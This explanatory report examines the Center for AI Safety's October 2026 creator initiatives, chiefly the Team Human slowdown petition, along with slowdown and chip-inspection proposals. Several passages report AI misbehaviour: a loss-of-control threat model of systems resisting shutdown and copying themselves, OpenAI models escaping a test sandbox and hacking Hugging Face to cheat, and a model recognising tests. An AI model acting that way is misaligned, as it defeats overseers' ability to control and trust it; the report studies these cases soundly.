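# The Center for AI Safety's three creator initiatives of October 2026

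## The Center for AI Safety and the autumn of 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence through research, policy advice and public advocacy. On 8 October 2026 it announced three efforts to tell people who do not follow AI about those risks. Team Human is a petition for an international slowdown of AI development, which creators (people or teams who publish videos or posts to their own audience) share with their followers. The Soundtrack of Safety was a songwriting contest about life with AI. The RenAIssance Retreat was a private meeting in Los Angeles for people from entertainment and philanthropy. In its press release, CAIS said it aimed to make the public more aware of AI risk and to increase "public pressure for regulatory action on AI safety".

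The second aim is much harder to achieve than the first, because a popular video can raise awareness by itself, but pressure works only if legislators feel it. Devin Kim, CAIS's president, defended the campaign on democratic grounds, saying in the release that AI development had gone ahead without "any meaningful democratic input or public accountability".

CAIS also wrote that it had launched all three initiatives "over the past week", which does not fit the dates it gave further down. Team Human did begin that week, on 3 October, and the retreat ran from 6 to 8 October, ending on the day of the announcement. But CAIS and its partner HiiiWAV, an Oakland incubator for creative technology, had announced the song contest on 17 September, three weeks before the release, and it ended with a live final on 3 October. Only the petition was still open by the time most people could have read about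 the initiatives.

### Who runs CAIS and who pays for it

Much of CAIS's work has served people who study AI or want to. *CAIS Field Building* describes the workshops, competitions and fellowships CAIS has run for them, along with a course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley.

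Kim joined him on 2 June 2026 in the new post of president. He came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he was an early employee and led work on the tools for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how an already trained model behaves. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he took charge of its research mission, strategy and dealings with policymakers and the national security world. On the same day, CAIS set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, under the former naval officer Isaac Harris, to bring AI developers together with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The public campaign through YouTube and Hollywood is therefore only one part of how CAIS hopes to influence the government.

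The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) raises money from philanthropists. When it hired Josué Estrada as chief operating officer, it gave him the task of deepening "long-term philanthropic partnerships" with institutions and with individuals in the technology industry and beyond. The release announcing the October initiatives identifies no donor for any of them, and the only sums in it are the contest's prizes.

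### What CAIS is afraid of

CAIS became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included what Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* calls "most of the major players in AI theory and development", among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument or proposal, which was probably its strength, since people who agreed on very little else could sign it.

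Hendrycks and two colleagues gave a fuller account the same year in the paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Some of the dangers it describes don't depend on exotic assumptions. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen or run a propaganda campaign. Companies or armies could race one another and skimp on safety to stay ahead. A laboratory could have an accident or let thieves copy a dangerous model.

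The remaining danger is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. Developers train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the result. The system may pursue something slightly different from what they intended. While it is weak, they can fix this defect. But a system better than its overseers at planning, writing software and acting on the internet would have a reason to prevent them from correcting it or switching it off, because either would interfere with almost any goal it had. It might also be able to prevent them, by hiding what it was doing, copying itself to other computers, or acquiring money and computing power. The argument does not depend on the system being conscious or hating anyone. People who make it worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI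 that would far exceed people at almost all intellectual tasks. Others think such forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is, an objection The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in an article on AI safety groups and influencers.

Both camps could cite an incident from July 2026 in support of their views. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could attack computer systems. It had loosened their safeguards for the test and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. As Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models found a flaw in another vendor's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. They were looking for secret information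 to help them with the test, rather than solving the problems themselves.

This falls well short of what CAIS means by losing control. OpenAI had asked for some kind of attack by prompting the models to pursue "advanced exploitation". Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and responded to it, largely with its own AI, and both companies published accounts within days. The incident is still uncomfortable because the models got through a barrier that their makers had relied on and hit a target that nobody had chosen for them. CAIS used stronger language in its newsletter, under the headline *AISN #78: Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

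### From experts to everybody else

The 2023 statement relied on the authority of scientists and executives. CAIS took a different approach in May 2025, when it made John Sherman its director of public engagement. Sherman, a television journalist with a Peabody Award, had become alarmed about AI and started a podcast, *For Humanity*, which by CAIS's count had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. His job was to turn AI risk into "a kitchen-table conversation". The Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* included plans for new podcasts, emotional video advertisements, local organising and "strategic influencer collaborations". CAIS was therefore planning to work through creators at least 17 months before Team Human began.

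Sherman did not soften the message. Extinction, he said in the same announcement, meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

Sherman still held the post on 12 May 2025, the date of a podcast episode that My Podcast Data lists with his CAIS title, but he had lost it by 22 November. The explanation in circulation is secondhand. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, a user called dirk cited a tweet by Liron Shapira. According to the tweet, CAIS fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. In the replies, one user thought such remarks came dangerously close to inciting violence, and another answered that Sherman had not called for violence. A third, who claimed no knowledge of the case, said that an organisation trying to pass laws may have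 to watch its words for the sake of its allies, so the job might not have suited him.

If the account is right, it shows a difficulty facing any mass campaign about extinction. The organisers want people to take the danger literally but need them to respond by signing petitions. CAIS's tone has changed since. The word "extinction" does not appear in the October 2026 release, where Kim talks about giving people a stronger voice and the partners talk about work, art and agency.

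CAIS later advertised for a head of public engagement, including in *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, and gave the job to Rochelle Nadhiri on 8 June 2026. She had been head of communications at Robinhood, the share-trading app, and before that had managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. The Center for AI Safety (2026) asked her to turn research into "narratives that reach and move audiences beyond the technical community". Kim added that CAIS had made its name in research and was ready to do the same in "policy and culture". The October initiatives followed four months later.

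In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that other AI safety organisations were also signing up content creators, mostly science educators and people who already posted about AI. The organisations thought the public would be more willing to believe their predictions now that AI was advancing so visibly. Some wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly wanted people to know that time might be short.

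### July to October 2026

The public was more attentive to the predictions that autumn, though CAIS had little to do with it. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years building models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four voluntary commitments. Team Human started four days later.

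Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to the Associated Press in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives toned this down in public. His former colleagues' reactions made the resignation hard to dismiss. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate".

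Politicians responded within about two days. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Heads of AI companies also urged a slowdown.

Trump had dismissed talk of a threat to humanity as a "hoax" meant to help China, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The accord he then signed covers frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Infosecurity Magazine set out its terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

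- Each company keeps internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems nobody meant them to enter.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs the faults it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
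- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he meant to appoint someone to oversee it, with a committee of about ten. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may build stronger models. The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", so a campaign could still press for legislation. But CAIS was asking for regulation in the week after the president announced that the industry would police itself.

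All this makes the effect of the October initiatives hard to isolate. Coxon had reached a vast audience in a few days, with news agencies repeating what he said, so a poll showing more concern in October than in August would be very little evidence that songs or YouTube videos had an effect. The public's worries also only partly matched CAIS's. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* reported that one 81-year-old woman at Oakland Tech Week, where the song contest held its final, wanted help getting Google's chatbot off her devices, and that people protested against surveillance, autonomous weapons and high rents outside an OpenAI conference in San Francisco that week. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from dangers already present, such as the use of AI in war.

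### The statement against Anthropic

CAIS continued to collect signatures from eminent people. On 18 November 2026 it published a statement, "MisAnthropic", which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists among the signers the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. xAI competes with Anthropic and used to employ Kim. Some signers want AI development to slow down, and others want it to speed up.

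Their complaint was that Anthropic had used its reputation for caution to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its promises. Part of this is on the record. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Its filing for a stock market listing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. CAIS alleges that the company also worked to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. This time CAIS published when investors had the most reason to read it, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

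## Team Human: the creators' campaign

Team Human, the petition for a slowdown, began on Saturday, 3 October 2026. More than 60 well-known creators lead it, according to *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They include Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who builds elaborate contraptions on camera; the animated science channel Kurzgesagt; and Rebecca Zamolo, who films games and challenges for families.

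Groups worried about AI had mostly worked with science educators until then, sometimes intensively. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators that ended with an event in Berkeley. Team Human includes science channels such as MinuteEarth and Kyle Hill, but also Preston, who plays Minecraft, Jeremy Ethier, who teaches weightlifting, and the musician RoomieOfficial. Hardly anyone subscribes to these channels to hear about AI, so they can reach people who would never click on a video about superintelligence, but a creator has only a few minutes to explain why the subject matters.

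### From a video to a lawmaker

A creator first publishes a video explaining what is worrying about AI and asking viewers to sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named three participants who had done so in its release of 8 October: Lindsay Nikole, who makes videos about animals; Kyle Hill; and Species, a channel about AI run by Drew Spartz, one of the campaign's founders. CAIS wrote in its newsletter that "many" of the creators had published videos, so presumably some had only lent their names.

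The link takes viewers to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a single long page with the petition at the top. The petition's statement is two sentences long. The first is "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it", and in the second the signers join "a chorus of experts" in calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Visitors sign by entering a first and last name, an email address, a country and a postal code, then pressing a button marked "Count Me In". Team Human says it uses the postal code to send the signature to the signer's "district representative". It also promises, just below the button, that CAIS will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels "this fall".

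The page then lists other things signers can do, and a separate link invites other creators to join. An email address may be more useful to a campaign like this than a signature, because the organisers can write to signers again and ask for something harder, such as calling a legislator's office.

Further down the page, Team Human describes the danger in a series of questions. They begin with how much of the internet has to be fake, go on to scams, deepfakes and children growing up with algorithms that no parent chose, and end with AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. The last item links to CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction, a word that CAIS left out of its October release.

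In early October the petition page's code contained an instruction to search engines not to list it, which may have been left over from before the launch. While the instruction was in place, people would have reached the petition mainly through links, which made the videos even more important.

The postal code a signer enters on the form does not always identify a legislator. In the United States it usually identifies one member of the House of Representatives, but some codes straddle two districts and the form has no field for a street address. The method works badly for the European Parliament because most EU countries elect their members from national lists, so a signer in Madrid or Paris has no district representative there. Eight EU countries, including Croatia and Estonia, are missing from the form's country menu, and their residents have to choose "Other". People in India, Brazil or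 Britain can also sign, but their laws are not made in Washington or Brussels.

The organisers could avoid most of this problem by giving each politician a national total. A more awkward problem is that House members do not vote on treaties, which go to the Senate. An American's signature may therefore reach a politician who can help only indirectly, by holding hearings, writing domestic laws or pressing the president.

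### Signatures, views and the promised delivery

CAIS's release came out five days after the launch and includes no signature or view counts. A brief search in early December 2026 did not find a signature total, view figures for the main launch videos, or any report that CAIS had delivered the petition. Such figures may exist, but they were not in the places where a campaign would normally publicize them.

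Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, pointed out on 6 October that the delivery had been promised but had not yet happened. Between then and 24 November, the headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered cyberattacks, the midterm elections and Anthropic's stock market listing, but no delivery. This is weak evidence that none took place. Organisations usually publicise the delivery of a large petition, but CAIS could have reported it inside an issue or met legislators without publicity.

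CAIS also had a good reason to wait before delivering the signatures. The midterm elections on 3 November fell in the middle of the autumn period it had promised, when members of Congress were busy campaigning. CAIS reported in a headline in its 10 November newsletter that the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, so the Congress that meets in January ought to be a better audience. Delivering the signatures by the end of autumn would send them to the old Congress, including members about to leave, but holding them until January would miss the date CAIS set itself.

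The missing signature total matters because a petition works by showing lawmakers how many people support it. Team Human tells visitors that governments "won't act without seeing how much the public cares" and that their signatures will show them. The petition can't do this until lawmakers have a number, however many people have watched the videos.

### Whose campaign it is

CAIS has described its part in Team Human in different ways. In its 8 October release, it first claimed the launch as its own, then wrote that Team Human had launched the campaign "with support from CAIS". In its 13 October newsletter, under a headline about creators leading the campaign, it reported the launch of "a public movement". According to Diario TI, Team Human names Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz as its founders.

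"Support" is probably the most accurate word for CAIS's role, as long as it does not suggest a minor one. The founders and the other creators supply the audience, and CAIS connects them to government. The creators would have struggled to get a petition to congressional offices and Brussels by themselves. CAIS had long wanted to work with influencers but had no following of this size. The release opens with a bolder claim, perhaps because nonprofits also use press releases to show donors what they have been doing.

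The question matters because politicians treat a movement of YouTubers and their fans differently from a lobbying campaign with famous endorsers. They have seen many interest groups disguise their campaigns as spontaneous public feeling, a practice known as astroturfing. Team Human isn't a clear case of it. The organisers name CAIS and link to it right under the signature form, and at least one founder had his own channel on the subject. But the first description of the leadership that visitors read is "your favorite creators", and someone who only watches a video might never learn that a policy organisation is involved.

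Team Human states that nobody paid the creators to sign. As Diario TI reported, it also acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which creators have to label as sponsored. A creator could take money from CAIS for a labelled video in August and sign the petition in October without being paid for it, but the earlier payment might well make the creator more willing to sign.

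It is unclear whether this describes any actual signer. The search in December found neither a creator who had demonstrably both signed and accepted a CAIS sponsorship nor a list of the videos CAIS has sponsored. Without such a list, checking would require looking for sponsorship labels on the channels of more than 60 creators. It is also unknown how much the campaign cost and who paid for the website and any staff.

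### What 300 million subscribers amount to

Team Human advertises creators with "300M+ subscribers", and CAIS used the same figure in its release, correctly calling them "combined subscribers". The counts on the campaign's site support the total. The 21 largest channels have about 276 million subscribers between them, and the remaining forty or so need to average only 600,000 each to reach 300 million.

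Most of the total comes from a few channels. Rober has 83.1 million subscribers, Kurzgesagt 25.6 million and Zamolo 23.3 million. Together they have 132 million, or 44% of 300 million. Rober alone accounts for more than a quarter of the campaign's reach on this measure, while the forty smallest channels together account for about 8%.

The combined subscriber count differs from the number of people subscribed, however, because it counts some people more than once. A fan of science videos might easily follow Kurzgesagt, MinuteEarth and Kyle Hill, and would then be counted three times. Some people have several accounts, and many accounts remain subscribed to channels that their owners stopped watching years ago. A whole family may watch through one account, but this is unlikely to make up for the overlap among channels with similar audiences. Diario TI also distinguished combined subscribers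 from individual people when the campaign began, and added that a creator's signature does not mean the creator's followers have joined.

A channel's subscriber count also differs from the number of people who watch a given video. YouTube is more likely to show a new video to subscribers, but many of them will ignore it. People who don't subscribe can also watch, so a successful video may have more viewers than its channel has subscribers. The size of the audience depends mostly on which creators published an appeal and how well it did.

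CAIS's three examples are not encouraging on this point. Hill has 2.83 million subscribers. Nikole and Species must each have fewer than 2.5 million, because neither is among the 21 largest channels, the smallest of which has that many. Together the three channels have under 8 million subscriptions, less than 3% of the advertised total. CAIS did not say in the release whether Rober, Kurzgesagt or Zamolo had made a video, though an appeal by any one of them would have been a more impressive example.

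The advertised figure could be far from the number of signatures. Suppose one person in 10,000 (0.01%) signs, or one in 1,000 (0.1%). These rates and the table's assumptions about overlap and viewing are only illustrations.

| Who receives the appeal | Number of people | Signatures at 0.01% | Signatures at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subscription is a different person, and all of them see the appeal | 300 million | 30,000 | 300,000 |
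| Each person follows three of the channels, and all of them see the appeal | 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Each person follows three of the channels, and three in ten see the appeal | 30 million | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The same 300 million subscribers could produce 3,000 signatures or 300,000 without anyone misreporting anything. Even the largest number is modest when divided by district. If all 300,000 signers lived in the United States, each of the 435 members of the House would receive about 690 signatures, from a district of roughly 760,000 people. At 30,000 signatures, each would receive about 69. A congressional office might notice 690 constituents who agree on an unusual subject, particularly if some also telephone, but it could easily overlook 69.

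Some of the subscribers are also too young to vote. Zamolo, Preston and Fun Squad, a family channel, have 54.6 million subscriptions between them, and children make up much of their audience. The petition form does not ask for the signer's age, so the organisers would have trouble telling a legislator how many signatures came from voters.

### Why the creators signed

Team Human displays short explanations from three of the creators. Joseph's Machines, whose channel shows elaborate chain-reaction devices, refers to July 2026, when "hundreds of AI models" escaped from a test and hacked a real company to cheat. Lindsay Nikole writes that she signed to protect the environment and that she fears for critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos, who makes very short videos, wants to fight AI-generated misinformation.

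Only the first of these, which refers to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, is closely connected to the statement they signed. The break-in is the kind of incident to cite for the worry that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. It had also drawn attention in Congress by the time the creators took it up. In August, *AISN #79* reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack, and that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

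The website's explanation is fair about the cheating, but it makes the event sound slightly more frightening than it was. OpenAI was testing several models, so "hundreds" probably refers to agents, separate running copies that each work on a task. The explanation also leaves out that OpenAI itself asked for an attack.

Nikole's concern for the environment is less closely connected to control. Companies use a great deal of electricity and water to train and run AI, so an agreement that limited the training of stronger models would presumably save some of both. But people could still use existing models without limit, and a country could comply with the slowdown while building more data centres to run them. Someone concerned mainly with the environment would more naturally ask for limits on energy use.

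Misinformation is an even worse fit, because the tools that produce it are already on the market. Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* describes a YouTube channel of mostly AI-generated videos that falsely announced Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. President Trump shared two of the clips. Governor Gavin Newsom's staff worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed. A halt to frontier development would not have stopped any of this, because whoever made the videos did not need a stronger model.

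Signing anyway is defensible, because people often support the same policy for different reasons. A voter who wants slower AI to protect rivers still supports the policy. The 2023 statement on extinction benefited from the same flexibility, and Team Human encourages it by presenting fake content, scams and extinction as parts of one problem with one remedy.

Legislators will later have difficulty deciding what the signatures mean. Suppose Congress passed a strict law on labelling deepfakes and another on the water that data centres use. Hoyos and Nikole might reasonably feel they had got much of what they wanted, but the danger that Joseph's Machines describes would be unchanged. A petition that draws on all three concerns can't show how many signers would be content with the two laws. Three explanations selected by the organisers also can't show how common each concern is among more than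 60 creators.

### What the creators have at stake

Creators also have a professional interest in AI because advertising pays for much of their work, and they now compete for it with AI-generated videos that cost almost nothing to produce. Semafor reported that YouTube had become increasingly concerned over the past year about sophisticated AI-generated videos on its platform, most of which were not political and were made to earn advertising money.

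Competition for young viewers is especially intense. WTOP News' *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from ‘AI slop’ videos* (2026) covers a letter that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, sent in April to the chief executives of YouTube and Google. "Slop" is low-quality material that people generate in bulk with AI. The signers, 135 organisations and about 100 individual experts, described fast, bright videos that hold children's attention and distort their sense of reality. Fortune (2026) reported Fairplay's finding that the top slop channels for children had earned over $4.25 million in annual revenue. That is very little by YouTube's standards, but a channel without actors, animators or writers keeps most of what it earns. Zamolo, Preston and Fun Squad compete for the same children with videos that people must plan, perform and edit.

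YouTube replied that it allows AI-generated videos on its children's app only from a small set of high-quality channels and requires creators everywhere to disclose realistic AI content. Fairplay considered this inadequate. The disclosure rule exempts clearly unrealistic material, including animation, which many small children watch, and labels don't help children who can't read.

A creator's face and voice are also easy to copy. YouTube's "likeness protection" programme alerts creators, journalists and public figures when someone uses their faces in deepfakes without permission. Team Human appeals to the worry about being copied when it asks how many artists have to compete with "copies of themselves".

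Another risk is to the trust between creators and their audiences. In August 2026 Hank Green, one of the most popular science educators on YouTube, who had worked with AI safety groups, said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. Chatbots often use this phrase, and fans suspected that AI had written his script. Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that Green denied this but admitted to using AI in his research, which set off a backlash within days. Many other creators then began to reconsider how they used AI.

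Joining a campaign called Team Human would obviously appeal to a creator who saw this happen, because it shows a suspicious audience which side the creator is on. It is also a little risky, because the statement does not commit signers to giving up AI in their own work, and fans who discovered a signer using it for research or editing might be even less forgiving than Green's were.

These interests help explain why so many creators signed, but the petition would do little to protect those interests. Fairplay's letter proposed measures that would: labels on all AI-generated videos, a ban on such videos in the children's app, an end to recommending them to anyone under 18, and a switch for parents to turn them off. Team Human's statement contains no demands on YouTube. A slowdown might delay better video generators, but videos from the current ones would continue to fill the site. The petition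 was therefore an oddly indirect way for the creators to defend their incomes, if that was their main aim.

Signing even carries some risk for the creators. Google owns YouTube and is building frontier AI, so they are asking governments to restrain the company that pays them. The risk is probably small, because the statement names no company and each creator is one of many signers.

### Reception

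The December search found no published criticism that named Team Human, and therefore no replies from the organisers. The campaign may have attracted too little notice to provoke opponents, or there may have been too much other AI news that week.

Diario TI came closest to a critical reading. Besides treating the subscriber figure with caution, it noted that Team Human's proposed measures come from its promoters and that no government has approved them. It added that a list of supporters can't replace a scientific assessment of the risks, or of whether the measures would work. This is true of any petition, but it matters here because Rober's and Zamolo's signatures are evidence of their own views, and neither is an authority on whether AI is escaping human control. The organisers seem to have anticipated this objection when they included the "chorus of experts" in the statement.

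## Team Human's demand: an international slowdown

Anyone who signs the petition endorses a global slowdown by international agreement, but the statement leaves open what would slow down, by how much and for how long. The plan further down the page is more definite. Team Human presents it as a demand for "one thing", slower AI, though it has at least five parts:

- Nobody builds AI smarter than humans until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead.
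- Governments track and guard the specialised chips that companies use to build frontier AI.
- Governments restrict how and when companies build new systems.
- The United States, China and other major countries slow down together and enforce safety standards.
- An international watchdog checks that they comply, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

A ban on smarter-than-human AI would let companies develop AI as fast as they liked until they reached a set limit, while a slowdown would make them progress more slowly without ever requiring them to stop. The plan combines both policies, but the two sentences that people sign mention only the slowdown.

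The plan sets no limit on chips or computing power, gives no date, and includes no test for deciding when a system is smarter than a human. These details would be hard to include in a petition for Minecraft viewers, but whether a slowdown can work depends on them, and others have tried to supply them.

### Why the plan starts with chips

A company that builds frontier AI needs data, software, skilled people, electricity and chips. Anyone can copy data and software in minutes, and people take ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips, however, are physical objects that few companies can make. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips running together in giant data centres.

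Team Human wants governments to track chips "exactly like" the ingredients of nuclear and biological weapons. The comparison is fair only for nuclear weapons, because inspectors account for uranium and plutonium but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

In a register of chips, the manufacturer might record every chip it sells and who bought it. The owner would report which building the chip is in and any later sale. Inspectors would visit the building and compare what they find with the list. Governments could then set a ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train a single model, and raise it slowly. Rodriguez calls this a speed limit.

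They can enforce such a ceiling by counting chips, because computing power is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Suppose the ceiling equals the work of 10,000 chips over 100 days. A company with 1,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to reach it. A small amount of cheating would therefore do little harm, at least while training methods stayed the same.

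Rodriguez also describes a lighter kind of rule, the safety checkpoint. Companies can build what they like until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as expert hacking. They must then prove they can control the model before making it stronger. A company with a safe model would lose almost no time. But someone has to judge the proof, and the tests are unreliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A checkpoint also applies only once the dangerous model exists and somebody could steal it. Team Human's condition that scientists must first agree on safety is also a checkpoint, and has the same problem with evidence.

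Chip tracking is the part of the plan closest to becoming law, though not because of the campaign. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Congress was negotiating over three export-control bills and might add them to defence legislation due by the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. The bills are meant to tighten restrictions on exports of American technology, whereas a treaty would need tracking that reassured both sides. Inspectors could use the same chip register for either purpose, but China has little reason to welcome one meant to enforce restrictions against it.

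### What an inspector could check

CAIS researchers Choussat and Khoja gave the fullest account of inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), published two months before the petition. They proposed "whole-lab inspection", an idea they credit to Hendrycks, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the buildings, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. Neither CAIS nor Team Human has adopted the proposal as the campaign's plan.

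Choussat and Khoja propose sending people to verify a treaty, without trying to protect trade secrets. Their proposal is meant to avoid the wait for devices that can confirm what a chip is doing without revealing those secrets, which many people assume a treaty requires. Such devices are not yet robust against a government that controls the building. It could extract the secret keys from the hardware, or even use a laser to flip individual bits, and so pass off one kind of work as another.

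According to the AI Frontiers article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Inspectors could use these records to pick out the jobs using the most computing power and ask what they were for. They could then enforce fairly detailed rules, such as forbidding AI agents to start training runs by themselves or work unsupervised beyond a set time, or allowing a given data centre to run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also examine post-training and allow it for medicine or safety but not for general ability.

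A country might still hide a whole project. Choussat and Khoja would look for one by obtaining chipmakers' production and sales records, subtracting the chips in declared data centres, and checking satellite images and electricity use for the rest. This should catch anything really large. But if ten million advanced chips existed and the records were wrong by 1%, the 100,000 missing chips would fill a very large data centre, and inspectors would depend on noticing the building or its power supply. Chips smuggled before the register existed would be the hardest to find.

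Inspectors also can't see ideas in people's heads, so a researcher could work out a better training method on a few ordinary computers and save it for later. Even if inspectors read every log, they would not learn whether a model was safe, which even its makers have trouble determining.

The inspectors would also need companies to let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, whom they invited from friendly organisations. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting all of that access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Chinese government inspectors would meet far more resistance. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets through spies and hackers. That may be true, but it is hard to imagine American politicians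 treating theft, which companies have to stop, as equivalent to inspections that companies would be legally obliged to help with.

An agreement would also have to define a breach. An undeclared data centre, chips missing from the register or a training run above the ceiling would be clear cases. A harder case would be a company that stayed under the ceiling but found a better method and built a far more capable model than anyone expected, which would defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it. Inspectors could forbid the company to deploy the model, but its researchers would still know how to build it.

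### Four allies who want different things

Team Human tells visitors that it is joining a large movement and links to the people it counts as part of it. They agree that AI could become too powerful to control, but Diario TI warned when the campaign began that this agreement did not commit them to the same scope, timetable or method.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the closest proposal to Team Human's ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Team Human describes the signers as "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state", which could be read as hundreds of laureates, but the Center for AI Safety itself counted five.

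The statement has no definition precise enough to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has tried to turn the idea into a treaty. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving people free to use current AI. This goes well beyond a slowdown. Nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins, so companies would have to stop long before that point.

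"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July, is much more cautious. Its signers asked Washington to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI. They wanted these tools to be ready before anyone had to use them. As Shivam pointed out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they were not calling for a pause or proposing to slow today's models.

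Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. But an employee who thought a slowdown might never be necessary could also sign honestly. Team Human accurately says that more than 1,300 employees asked government to make a slowdown possible (Diario TI found 1,386 names on 6 October). Still, a visitor who reads this under the heading "slow down AI" may think they all want one now.

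In September, the company leaders went further than their employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

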